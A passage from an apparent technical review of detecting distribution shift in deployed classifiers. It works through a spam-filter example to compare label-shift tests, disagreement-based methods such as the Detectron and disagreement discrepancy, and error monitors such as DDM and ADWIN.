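It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume label shift where there is none. Deployment 1 is a covariate shift in which payment requests rise to 80% of mail. The true spam rate is 66%, but black-box shift estimation would give 87%. In deployment 3, payment requests make up half the mail, as in training, so the method would give the old spam rate of 45%, although the true rate is 20%. The true rate is also 20% in deployment 4, where the method's estimate is exactly right.

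Nor are these the only two readings. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) deals with shifts that combine the two, such as a label shift followed by a covariate shift. In such a combination,

P_use(x, y) = a(x) b(y) P_train(x, y)

For any positive b(y), one can choose a(x) so that the result matches the new mix of messages. The odds of spam could therefore have changed by any positive factor, the same for every kind of message. This factor is 1 under covariate shift and 0.31 under label shift, and unlabeled mail can't rule out the values in between. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) makes the general point that an arbitrary shift may not be identifiable from labeled old data and unlabeled new data. An operator who assumes label shift needs a reason from outside the data, for example that the label causes the inputs.

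### The mixture check

Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If P(X|Y) is fixed, the new mail must be a mixture of the old spam and the old legitimate mail. With only two kinds of message, this requirement is weak, because any share of payment requests between 18.2% and 88.9% is possible at some spam rate. The 80% share in deployment 1 falls in this range, although that deployment is not a label shift. A share of 10% would rule out label shift because it would require a negative spam rate.

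The check becomes more demanding when there are more kinds of message than labels. Suppose the operator divides plain messages into newsletters and personal messages. In training, newsletters made up 19% of mail (4% spam and 15% legitimate) and personal messages 31% (1% spam and 30% legitimate). Two later batches of mail contain the same share of payment requests:

| | Among old spam | Among old legitimate mail | Batch A | Batch B |
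|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment requests | 88.9% | 18.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Newsletters | 8.9% | 27.3% | 23.6% | 44.1% |
| Personal messages | 2.2% | 54.5% | 44.1% | 23.6% |

Batch A passes because its payment requests imply a spam rate of 20%, and at that rate newsletters should make up 0.2 × 8.9% + 0.8 × 27.3% = 23.6% of mail, which matches the observed share. Newsletters were at most 27.3% of either spam or legitimate mail, so no mixture of the two could produce the 44.1% in Batch B, which therefore fails. Black-box shift estimation would miss this failure because the filter flags 32.3% of both batches, so the method would estimate 20% spam for each.

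Real samples never match a mixture exactly, so Vaz and colleagues turned the check into a statistical test. It finds the mixture closest to the new data and measures the remaining gap:

T = min over p of D(p F_spam + (1 − p) F_legit, F_new)

Here F and D can be the same as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If the kinds of message are ordered as in the table, T is 0 for batch A and 0.12 for batch B. The test then simulates data from a fitted mixture to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. Vaz and colleagues designed the test for continuous values such as a classifier's score. Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar check, which reweights the old examples by the estimated label frequencies and uses a kernel to compare them with the new inputs.

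Passing the test doesn't prove label shift. In one of the simulations by Vaz and colleagues, scores were centered on 2 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. When the later negative examples also had scores centered on 2, all the new data looked like old positives. The data therefore fit a valid mixture of 100% positives, although the true share was 60%. The test has little power in such cases.

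Batch A can also still be read as covariate shift. If each of the three kinds of message is as likely to be spam as in training, 32.2% of the batch is spam. This is slightly below the 32.6% calculated from two kinds, because newsletters, which are spam more often than personal messages, now make up a smaller part of plain mail. That lowers the spam rate among plain messages from 10% to 9.4%, so this covariate shift with three kinds of message is not exactly a covariate shift with two. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that covariate shift generally does not hold after inputs are merged in this way, whereas label shift always does. This is why Lipton and colleagues can replace a whole image with the classifier's prediction.

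The mixture check has no counterpart for covariate shift, because any mix of inputs within the training support is compatible with an unchanged P(Y|X). Batch B therefore rules out label shift but not covariate shift.

### Betting on a few labels

A few new labels can help decide between the two readings of deployment 4. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) tests a proposed correction with an imaginary bet that starts with a stake of 1. Each newly labeled message multiplies the stake by the corrected probability of the observed label divided by its old probability. A payment request multiplies the stake by 0.45/0.20 = 2.25 if it turns out to be legitimate and by 0.55/0.80 = 0.69 if it turns out to be spam.

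If the old probabilities are still right, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks it. If the correction is right, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.074 per labeled message, which is the KL(Y|X) calculated earlier. Since the logarithm of 20 is about 3, the stake should reach 20 after roughly 41 labeled messages, or about 19 if the operator labels only payment requests.

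The operator has to fix the correction before seeing these labels. Choi stresses that a win supports the correction over the old probabilities but doesn't show that the correction is exactly right. In deployment 3, a bet on the same 55% would win even sooner, after about 15 messages, although the true rate there is 30% and P(X|Y) has changed.

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, use unlabeled data in the bet as well. Each round supplies a few labeled examples and a larger batch of unlabeled ones. The test fits a new model to the labeled examples, predicts labels for the unlabeled ones, and computes a score K₀ that is high if many predictions are positive. It then does the same with M datasets drawn from the old distribution and multiplies the stake by

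e = (M + 1) K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M)

If nothing has changed, the new dataset is interchangeable with the others and e averages 1, even if the predictions are poor.

A growing stake shows only that the joint distribution has changed. Tenzer and colleagues need an assumption to identify what changed, and they consider two separately. If P(X|Y) is fixed, the label frequencies must have changed. If P(X) is fixed, P(Y|X) must have changed, which is a pure concept shift. An operator who wrongly assumed that P(X) was fixed in deployment 1 could mistake a covariate shift for a changed relation. Input-only detectors can check that assumption, but the assumption that P(X|Y) is fixed can be only partly tested without labels.

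One of their applications depends heavily on P(X|Y) being fixed. They tested whether one language model solved more mathematics problems than another, using a third model as a judge. Y is whether an answer is correct, and X is whether it matches the judge's own answer. The label-shift assumption therefore requires the judge to be equally accurate for both models. The judge was a Qwen model, and one of the two models being compared was built on a Qwen base. If related models tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's answers would match more of the Qwen-based model's wrong answers, which could make that model appear more accurate than it is.

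In simulations of label shift, the share of positive labels rose from 50% to 52%. When inputs and labels were strongly correlated and each round had 135 unlabeled examples, a test that used only the inputs quickly became almost certain to detect the change. A test that uses only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, so the version for concept shift gets its evidence by fitting the new model to the 15 labeled examples in each round. In deployment 5, this model would learn that both kinds of message are now spam more often. It labels each unlabeled message at random, using the probability it has learned, so it would predict spam more often than models fitted to old mail.

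This version was the most powerful of the methods compared in the concept-shift simulations. The unlabeled examples can't have added evidence of the change, so its advantage must come from betting better on the labeled ones. If the operator made the predictions with the old filter instead of fitting a new model each round, e would average 1 in deployment 5, and the stake would not tend to grow.

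## Disagreement between models as a warning sign

An input is ambiguous when rules that fit the training data disagree about it. An operator can look for such inputs without new labels by training several models on the same data, running them all on each incoming input, and flagging the inputs on which their answers differ. The mail filter's operator can list every rule that fits, because only eight rules are possible. An image classifier has too many possible rules to list, so its operator will notice an ambiguous image only if the trained models happen to disagree about it.

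### Ordinary ensembles

The simplest way to get several models is to train the same network several times from different random starting points, which gives a *deep ensemble*. Its members can all agree on a wrong answer, because they share a training algorithm that tends to produce models relying on whichever feature is easiest to learn. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, showed how strongly a network can favor color over shape. They trained it on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own color, so that both features predicted the label equally well. On digits with random colors, the network got only 12.3% right, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned the colors. A second network trained from another starting point would probably learn them too, and both would classify a pink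 5 as a 1, since every 1 in the training set was pink.

Agreement in such an ensemble reflects the training algorithm more than whether the data determine the label. According to *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026), a model that has learned a misleading correlation can be highly confident where it is wrong, because its uncertainty estimates inherit the mistake. More data of the same kind may not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the misleading feature behaves the same way in all the training environments, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

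### Training models to disagree

Since 2022, several methods have looked for disagreement on purpose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used a network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimizes

Σ_i L_fit(i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(i)

L_fit(i) measures how badly head i fits the labeled training data. L_MI(i, j) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on unlabeled inputs from the new setting, which is zero if the predictions are independent. L_reg(i) stops head i from giving every new input the same label by penalizing label frequencies far from an expected value. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms.

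In deployment 2 of the mail filter, 40% of mail contains a QR code. If both heads let these messages through, their predictions are identical and the mutual information is 0.61. If one head marks them as spam, the mutual information falls to 0.13, and neither head fits the training mail any worse. Both heads still have to mark payment requests as spam, because changing that would make them fit the training data too poorly.

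Lee and colleagues rewarded independent predictions, which give the heads more reason to use different features, such as the animal and the background in the cow pictures. Rewarding opposite answers would have let one head reverse another's prediction for every new input while relying on the same feature.

The heads alone don't show which rule is right, so the second stage obtains labels for the new inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets most of them right.

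One experiment used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. The new images also included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Method, with two networks or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
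| Ordinary ensemble, choosing a member with new labels | 36.0% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 82.4% |

New labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, which suggests that neither of its members had learned to sort by bird. The comparison favors the new method, because its training included unlabeled images of the new combinations. The new method did less well when a shortcut held only part of the time. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it reached 55.0% on the worst group, against 81.1% for a method designed for such partial shortcuts and tuned with group labels.

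Pagliardini and colleagues trained their models one after another. The first was trained in the usual way. The second also had to fit the training data, but was penalized for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabeled images. On the colored digits, the better of the two models reached 90.2% accuracy. The unlabeled images didn't have to show the same digits as the test images. When training and testing used only the digits 0 to 4, and the unlabeled images showed 5 to 9 in random colors, accuracy was 90.1%, against 27.1% for ordinary training.

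Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that both methods are highly sensitive to the choice of unlabeled data. Each worked well only when that data was near the method's own "sweet spot", and adding more models did not solve the problem in practice. An operator can't choose what unlabeled data comes in, so good benchmark results may not carry over to deployment.

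### The Detectron

These two methods aim for a model that works in the new setting. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, used the same idea to raise an alarm. Their test, the Detectron, starts with a deployed model f and asks how easily another model g can fit the training data while contradicting f on a small batch of new inputs. With n training examples and m new inputs, g minimizes

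1/(n + m) × [ Σ_train ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ_new ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) ]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small if g gives the correct label a high probability. The loss ℓ̃ is small if g spreads its probability over the labels that f did not choose. With two labels, ℓ̃ is the cross-entropy loss with the label f did not choose treated as correct.

The weight λ is 1/(m + 1). If each correct training example is worth one point, contradicting f on all m new inputs is worth m/(m + 1) points, which is less than one, so fitting the training data always takes priority.

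The full test has four steps:

1. Train g, and set aside the new inputs on which it contradicts f.
2. Train another model to contradict f on the remaining inputs, and repeat, up to five models in all.
3. Record the share of inputs on which at least one model contradicted f.
4. Do the same with 100 random batches of old inputs that f did not train on, and raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than for 95% of these.

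The fourth step is necessary because a model can always learn to contradict f on a few individual inputs by memorizing them.

Suppose there is no memorization. In deployment 2, g can disagree with the filter on every QR-code message without making extra mistakes on the training mail, so the share is about 40% and the Detectron raises an alarm. In deployment 1, payment requests have become more common, but g can't disagree with the filter about them without making many mistakes on the training mail. The share is therefore zero, and the Detectron raises no alarm. All four input-only detectors compared earlier would raise one for this fairly harmless shift.

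Ginsberg and colleagues tried the tests on three real shifts. The first was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble it. The second used Camelyon17, a set of lymph node tissue images, with new images from another hospital. The third used heart patients' records, with new records from other clinics. The table shows how often each test detected the shift in 100 random batches, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

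| Dataset | Deep ensemble, 10 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Deep ensemble, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 23% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
| Camelyon17 | 10% | 97% | 13% | 96% |
| Heart disease | 2% | 24% | 32% | 82% |

Both methods in the table measure disagreement. A version of the Detectron that measured the entropy of the models' combined predictions did better with 50 inputs, detecting the three shifts 92%, 100% and 100% of the time. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, as in D3, detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1 only 4% of the time with 50 images, though it detected the heart-disease shift 98% of the time.

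The Detectron is the better test for small batches. However, all three shifts lowered the models' performance, so these results don't show how often it raises an alarm over a harmless shift. The heart data may also have included a concept shift. A neural network's ranking score fell from 0.85 on the old records to 0.42 on the new ones, which is worse than guessing. This might mean that the features had a different relationship to the disease in the new clinics. The Detectron's alarm couldn't confirm this, because it would also have gone off if only the patients had changed.

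*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a successor to the Detectron designed to ignore harmless shifts. D3M needs no retraining and no training data after deployment. It learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer, draws many alternative sets of predictions from it, and records the highest rate at which any set differs from the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches of old inputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, D3M detects harmful shifts and seldom responds to harmless ones.

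The alternative predictions were too similar, so D3M draws each label at random from the predicted probabilities. Its disagreement rate therefore includes noise as well as ambiguity. Even if every alternative prediction gave a payment request an 80% chance of being spam, about 20% of the random labels would differ from the filter's answer. At the standard setting, the average disagreement would be 15% on the training mail and 18% in deployment 1, the same as the filter's error rates. In deployment 3 it would still be 15%, but the filter's error rate is 40%.

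Another successor, described in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025), generates network weights directly, which reduces the computation needed to train so many models. The paper reports better detection of harmful covariate shift than the closest comparable method.

### Disagreement discrepancy

Disagreement can also give an upper limit on a model's error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compare the deployed model f with a second model g, the critic:

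Δ(f, g) = (share of new inputs on which f and g differ) − (share of old inputs on which they differ)

If g were the true labeling rule, these shares would be f's error rates, and Δ would be exactly the increase in error. Nobody knows the true rule for the new inputs, so the method searches for the critic with the largest Δ. If the critic it finds has a Δ at least as large as that of the true rule, then apart from sampling error,

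error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + Δ(f, g)

Rosenfeld and Garg consider this condition reasonable because nature doesn't choose the true rule in order to make f fail.

They tested the limit on 11 image benchmarks, using simple linear critics that received only the network's final scores. Excluding networks trained to hide the difference between old and new images, the actual error stayed within the limit in 98.9% of cases. Four existing methods for estimating the error gave a figure at least as high as the actual error in only 12% to 30% of cases. But the limit differed from the actual error by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the most accurate of the other methods. The limit is therefore more useful for avoiding underestimates of the error than for estimating it accurately.

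Two later papers improved the search for a critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the losses used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues can fail to find the largest disagreement, however well they are minimized. A weak critic makes the limit too low. Their own loss found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, sought a tighter limit by assuming that where old and new inputs overlap, models should disagree no more on the new inputs than on the old ones. They report more accurate estimates.

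### The flexibility objection

A sufficiently flexible model can fit all the training data and still give any label to an input outside that data. If the critic can be any such model, some critic will disagree on every new input, and disagreement will show only that the input is new.

For the disagreement discrepancy, the problem is even worse. Summing over inputs,

Δ(f, g) = Σ [P_use(x) − P_train(x)], over every x on which f and g differ

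An unrestricted critic maximizes this sum by disagreeing with f on exactly those inputs that have become more common. The maximum is the total variation distance δ between the old and new inputs. In deployment 1, δ is 0.30, even though every message is familiar and every rule that fits well agrees with f on all of them. The critic's disagreement then shows only which messages became more common, which D3 could have found without labels.

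Marchant and colleagues point out that the Detectron gives new inputs only about 1/n as much weight. If n is 10,000, an unrestricted g scores better by disagreeing with f only on kinds of message that have become roughly 10,000 times as common, which in practice means kinds not seen before.

The objection also applies to real networks. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models learned to contradict f on nearly every image, old or new. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a second useful feature. The second model can then fit the training images as before and contradict the first whenever an image looks new. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), three models trained to disagree on images with a perfect shortcut fully disagreed, with complete confidence, on virtually every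 test image. This didn't happen with weaker shortcuts.

Some researchers deliberately train models to disagree so that they can detect novel inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a system for satellite images that blurs about 30% of its training images and trains several heads to agree on the clear ones and disagree on the blurred ones. This only makes the heads more likely to disagree on other unusual images. It doesn't mean that the data left the blurred images' labels uncertain, since those labels are known.

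The usual reply is to consider only some of the rules that fit the training data. For example, if a classifier must diagnose hypertension by a cutoff, every cutoff that fits the data gives the same diagnosis for a blood pressure of 230/135, even though that is higher than any reading in the data.

Rosenfeld and Garg generalize this reply. They consider a low error more likely than a very complex true rule when every "reasonably simple" rule that fits the old labels implies a low error on the new inputs. The same reasoning supports giving simpler rules more weight without excluding complex ones. For small decision trees, *REALITrees* (2026) lists every rule that fits well enough, so the result doesn't depend on which rules a search happens to find.

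This answers the objection, but the result now depends on the choice of rules. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points separated by a quadratic curve, testing three kinds of rule on the same new points. With straight-line rules, the models that fit the training data agreed even on points far from it. With quadratic rules, they disagreed only on the distant points, and with more complex rules, they also disagreed on nearby ones.

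The training data are little help in making this choice. If the true rule is more complicated than the permitted ones, the models may agree and all be wrong, as in an ordinary ensemble. Which rules count as simple also depends on how the network represents the input. When Rosenfeld and Garg tested networks trained to hide the difference between old and new images, the actual error stayed within their limit in only 75% of cases, because simple critics had too little information left to disagree.

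A preference for simple rules weakens ordinary ensembles, but it is also the remedy for flexible critics. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore look for the few simplest rules that fit, instead of only the simplest one. In the colored digits, these would include both color and shape. How many rules to include is a judgment about the problem, and someone who knows the subject can make it better than the training algorithm can.

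### Novel, disputed and relabeled inputs

A method that looks for disagreement may give no warning about a novel input. If the permitted rules are cutoffs, for example, they may all agree on the reading of 230/135. Giving no warning is reasonable if a higher reading never makes hypertension less likely. But if a faulty monitor produced the reading, the operator would want a warning and would need a separate check for novelty.

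These methods work better on familiar inputs where the rules disagree, provided the methods tolerate rules that fit slightly worse. Suppose the mail filter takes the supplier's billing method as an input and uses the rule with a 10% training error. The rule with a 15% error differs from it on payment requests to people whose suppliers bill by email. These requests make up 6.25% of the training mail and 37.5% of the mail in deployment 3, so the disagreement discrepancy is 0.31. The Detectron would miss this disagreement, because the second rule makes 500 more mistakes per 10,000 training messages and the total reward for disagreeing with the filter is worth less than one mistake. Lee and colleagues' method could find it if λ₁ were large enough.

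None of these methods can detect a label that changed after training, because the models were trained only on the old labels. The table gives the results for the filter without the billing method, ignoring sampling error and memorization and assuming that 70% of QR-code messages are spam. The upper limit is calculated with unrestricted critics.

| Deployment | Mail disputed in the Detectron test | Upper limit on error from the discrepancy | Actual error |
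|---|---|---|---|
| 1: more payment requests | None | 45% | 18% |
| 2: QR-code messages arrive | 40% | 55% | 21% if the filter marks them as spam, 37% if not |
| 3: payment requests mostly genuine | None | 15% | 40% |

The upper limit fails in deployment 3, even though the critic could be any rule, because Rosenfeld and Garg's proof assumes that one true rule holds for both old and new inputs, and here that rule has changed. The other methods have similar conditions. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that one rule is the best possible for both the training data and the new data, and Nguyen and colleagues define the failures they want to detect as ones in which the input distribution has changed. Ginsberg and colleagues state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift one can identify without labels.

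New labels can reveal the change, but not if the operator collects them only for inputs on which the models disagree. Suppose QR-code messages start to arrive, as in deployment 2, while the share of spam among payment requests falls to 30%. The models would disagree only on the QR-code messages, so no payment requests would be labeled. A random sample of 100 messages would include about 30 payment requests, of which about 21 would be legitimate, compared with the 6 expected from the training data.

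## Detectors that track a model's errors

An operator who has labels for recent messages can also check how often the filter is wrong. An error monitor automates this check by recording a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, and raising an alarm if the average rises too far. Lu and colleagues call such detectors the largest category of drift detection algorithms. According to the survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), they assume that drift has occurred if a model's performance has dropped by a statistically significant amount. But performance can drop for reasons other than concept shift, and some concept shifts don't change it.

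### The mail filter's error rate

The filter's mistakes are the spam among plain messages, which it lets through, and the legitimate payment requests, which it marks as spam:

error = P(plain) × P(spam | plain) + P(payment) × P(not spam | payment)

| | Mistakes on plain messages | Mistakes on payment requests | Error rate | Input-label relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.15 | |
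| Deployment 1 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.18 | Unchanged |
| Deployment 3 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.40 | Changed for payment requests |
| Deployment 5 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.15 | Changed for both kinds |

In deployment 1, the filter makes more mistakes only because payment requests, which are harder to classify, have become more common. In deployment 5, it makes more mistakes on plain messages and equally fewer on payment requests, so its overall error rate stays the same. If messages arrive independently, the monitor then receives zeros and ones with the same distribution as in training, and it can do no better than guess whether a shift has occurred. An input-only detector can't detect a pure concept shift for the same reason.

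An error monitor can therefore respond to a covariate shift and miss a concept shift. The filter misclassifies 10% of plain messages and 20% of payment requests, so a change in the mix of messages can change its overall error rate. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) claims that the best-known error monitor, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), cannot detect virtual drift because it uses only the labels. This is true of a model that is equally accurate on every kind of input, but not of this filter.

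### The Drift Detection Method

João Gama and three colleagues introduced DDM in 2004. After i labeled messages, it calculates the share p that the filter got wrong and the standard deviation of that share:

s = √(p (1 − p) / i)

The reasoning, as Sethi and Kantardzic explain it, is that a model's error rate should fall as it receives more examples, provided the distribution is stable. A significant rise therefore suggests drift. DDM remembers the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, and compares the current sum with them:

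- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- Alarm: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

DDM starts training a new model on incoming examples at the warning. The old model keeps making predictions until the alarm, when the new one replaces it.

Suppose the filter has classified 1,000 messages with an error rate of 0.15. Then s is 0.0113, the warning level is about 0.173 and the alarm level is about 0.184. If the mail now changes as in deployment 3, the filter gets 40% of messages wrong, but p rises slowly because it still averages in the first 1,000. After 100 more messages, there are about 190 mistakes in 1,100 messages, so p is 0.173. p + s is then about 0.184, which reaches the alarm level, so DDM raises the alarm.

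DDM reacts more slowly after a longer stable period because it averages all errors since the last drift, a weakness that *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes. The alarm would take about 290 more messages after 10,000 stable ones, and about 910 after 100,000. The Reactive Drift Detection Method keeps the same rule but discards outdated examples, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). Another variant, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), measures the distance between successive mistakes, which in deployment 3 would shrink from an average of 6.7 messages to 2.5. It was designed to catch gradual changes, which DDM tends to miss.

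### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page–Hinkley test, which STUDD also uses, goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial inspection. Its usual input is a model's errors. Let e_t be 1 if prediction t is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ē_t be the average error up to that point. The test keeps a running total:

U_n = Σ (e_t − ē_t − δ), over t from 1 to n

It raises an alarm when U_n exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold τ. The constant δ is the rise in the error rate that the operator will tolerate. While nothing changes, U_n falls by about δ per message, so its latest value is usually close to its lowest.

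With δ = 0.05 and τ = 20, deployment 3 would add about 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.20 per message to the total after a long stable period, so the alarm would come after about 100 messages. In deployment 1 the total would fall by about 0.02 per message, so the test would normally raise no alarm. A suitable δ can therefore prevent an alarm for this covariate shift, but it would also prevent one for a concept shift that raised the error rate by only three percentage points.

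Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN to spare users from having to guess how quickly changes will happen. It keeps a window of recent errors that grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks when it changes:

1. Add the latest error to the window.
2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
3. For each cut, compare the average errors of the two parts.
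4. If they differ by more than a threshold ε, report a change and discard the older data.

The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. For parts of n₀ and n₁ errors, n in total,

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The next table uses δ = 0.002, the setting used in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026). It shows roughly how many labeled messages each method would need after the change if mistakes occurred at exactly the expected rate.

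| Stable messages before the change | DDM, deployment 3 | ADWIN, deployment 3 | DDM, deployment 1 | ADWIN, deployment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 130 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 10,000 | 290 | 140 | 3,400 | No alarm |
| 100,000 | 910 | 150 | 8,300 | 12,000 |

ADWIN detects changes almost as quickly after a long stable period because it compares the newest errors directly with older ones. In deployment 1, both methods need a long record of the old error rate to detect such a small rise. After 1,000 messages, DDM is so close to its alarm level that chance could trigger an alarm. In deployment 5, neither method would raise an alarm except by chance.

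### Two kinds of mismatch

These problems are not peculiar to the mail filter. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder and colleagues proved that changes in error and changes in the input-label relation can come apart for any limited class of models, even without noise. They use the term *model drift* for cases where choosing the best model for each period separately gives a lower error than using the best single model throughout. There are then two kinds of mismatch:

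- First kind: the input-label relation changes, but there is no model drift.
- Second kind: the relation stays the same, but there is model drift.

"Limited" here means the class has a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Rules that call a blood pressure abnormal if it is above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single reading either label, but no cutoff can make the lower of two readings abnormal and the higher one normal.

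According to the theorem, a mismatch of the first kind is possible on any set of more than 4(d + 1) inputs. The proof works by counting labelings. For example, nine readings in ascending order can be labeled in 2⁹ = 512 ways, but cutoff rules can produce only 10 of these labelings. A cutoff can make between 0 and 9 mistakes, so there are at most 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of a best cutoff and its number of mistakes. Many of the 512 labelings must therefore share both with another labeling, and a stream can switch between two such labelings without any model drift.

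Suppose that, of nine readings, the five highest and the second-lowest are abnormal. The best cutoff separates the top five from the rest and makes one mistake. Later, the second-lowest and second-highest readings become normal. The best cutoff is the same and still makes one mistake, even though two labels have changed. The argument works for every finite d because adding an input doubles the number of labelings, while the number of combinations grows much more slowly.

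A mismatch of the second kind needs at most d + 1 inputs, provided the class contains more than 2^d models. Suppose a systolic pressure of 80 is abnormally low and one of 120 is normal, and each model calls readings above some cutoff abnormal. If all patients at first have a reading of 80, a cutoff below 80 is always right. If all later patients have a reading of 120, a cutoff above 120 is always right. No single cutoff is right for both groups, so there is model drift, although neither label has changed. For any suitable class, the proof constructs two periods whose inputs the models can fit separately but not together.

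Deployment 5 is a mismatch of the first kind, because the same rule is best before and after, with the same error. The mismatch arises from noise here, though the theorem doesn't require noise. In Deployment 1, by contrast, the filter's error rises without model drift, because no other rule would do better. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*. The error of a fixed model can change while the best model stays the same, and the reverse can also happen.

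More flexible models partly solve this problem. If a class of models can approximate any continuous function and error is measured as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, model drift occurs exactly when the relation changes. In deployment 5, the best probabilities change from 10% and 80% to 20% and 90%, so the squared error of the filter's old probabilities rises from 0.125 to 0.135, which a monitor could in principle detect.

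But squared errors can cancel too. If spam had risen to 16% of plain messages and 88% of payment requests, the squared error of the old probabilities would still be 0.125. The guarantee applies to models refitted to each period's data, and fitting very flexible models takes a lot of data. Hinder and colleagues conclude that no universal detector of real drift exists, partly because detecting it is equivalent to testing for conditional independence, a problem with no general solution.

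### The streaming experiment

Hinder and colleagues also measured how often such mismatches and false alarms happen. They built streams of six 250-point blocks and ran every setup 200 times. Nothing changed between the first and second blocks, both the inputs and the relation changed between the third and fourth, and only the inputs changed at the other boundaries. For the real-world datasets, they shuffled the data to remove any unknown drift, then switched labels to create known drift.

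They divided each block into halves and counted an alarm as correct only if it came in the first half of the fourth block. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real changes detected. A detector that raises an alarm only in that half-block scores 1. The table shows results for electricity market data and two synthetic datasets, SEA and STAGGER. Its last two columns refer to the electricity data.

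| Detector | F1, electricity | F1, SEA | F1, STAGGER | Alarms in the 7 half-blocks without a change | Real change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM, in an ensemble | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 5.4 | 96% |
| HDDM, in an ensemble | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 98% |
| ADWIN, with one model | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 32% |
| KSWIN, with one model | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 84% |
| ShapeDD | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 72% |

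HDDM tests moving averages of the errors with Hoeffding's inequality, and KSWIN compares recent and older errors with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. ShapeDD is unsupervised, so it looks for changes in the data without using a model's errors. Its F1 scores on the six datasets in the paper's tables ranged from 0.29 to 0.49. According to Hinder and colleagues, a perfect unsupervised detector would score 0.33, because it would also flag every change that affected only the inputs.

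DDM detected the real change on the electricity data almost every time, but it also raised alarms in most half-blocks where nothing had changed, partly because every model in the ensemble had its own detector. On SEA, the other error monitors in the table almost never detected the real change.

The experiment shows that error monitors can be unreliable even on simple streams, but it is weaker evidence for ShapeDD. The real change always coincided with a change in the inputs, so a detector could find it from the inputs alone. The blocks were also short. With 250 errors on each side of a cut, the formula above gives ADWIN a threshold ε of about 0.24, so the error rate would have to jump by about 24 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change.

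An experiment with fixed models in the same paper tested six detectors, including the Page–Hinkley test, on streams with 200 points before the change and 200 after it. Most of the detectors usually raised no alarm. When a detector did raise an alarm, the alarm was often false, except with KSWIN.

### Errors or causes

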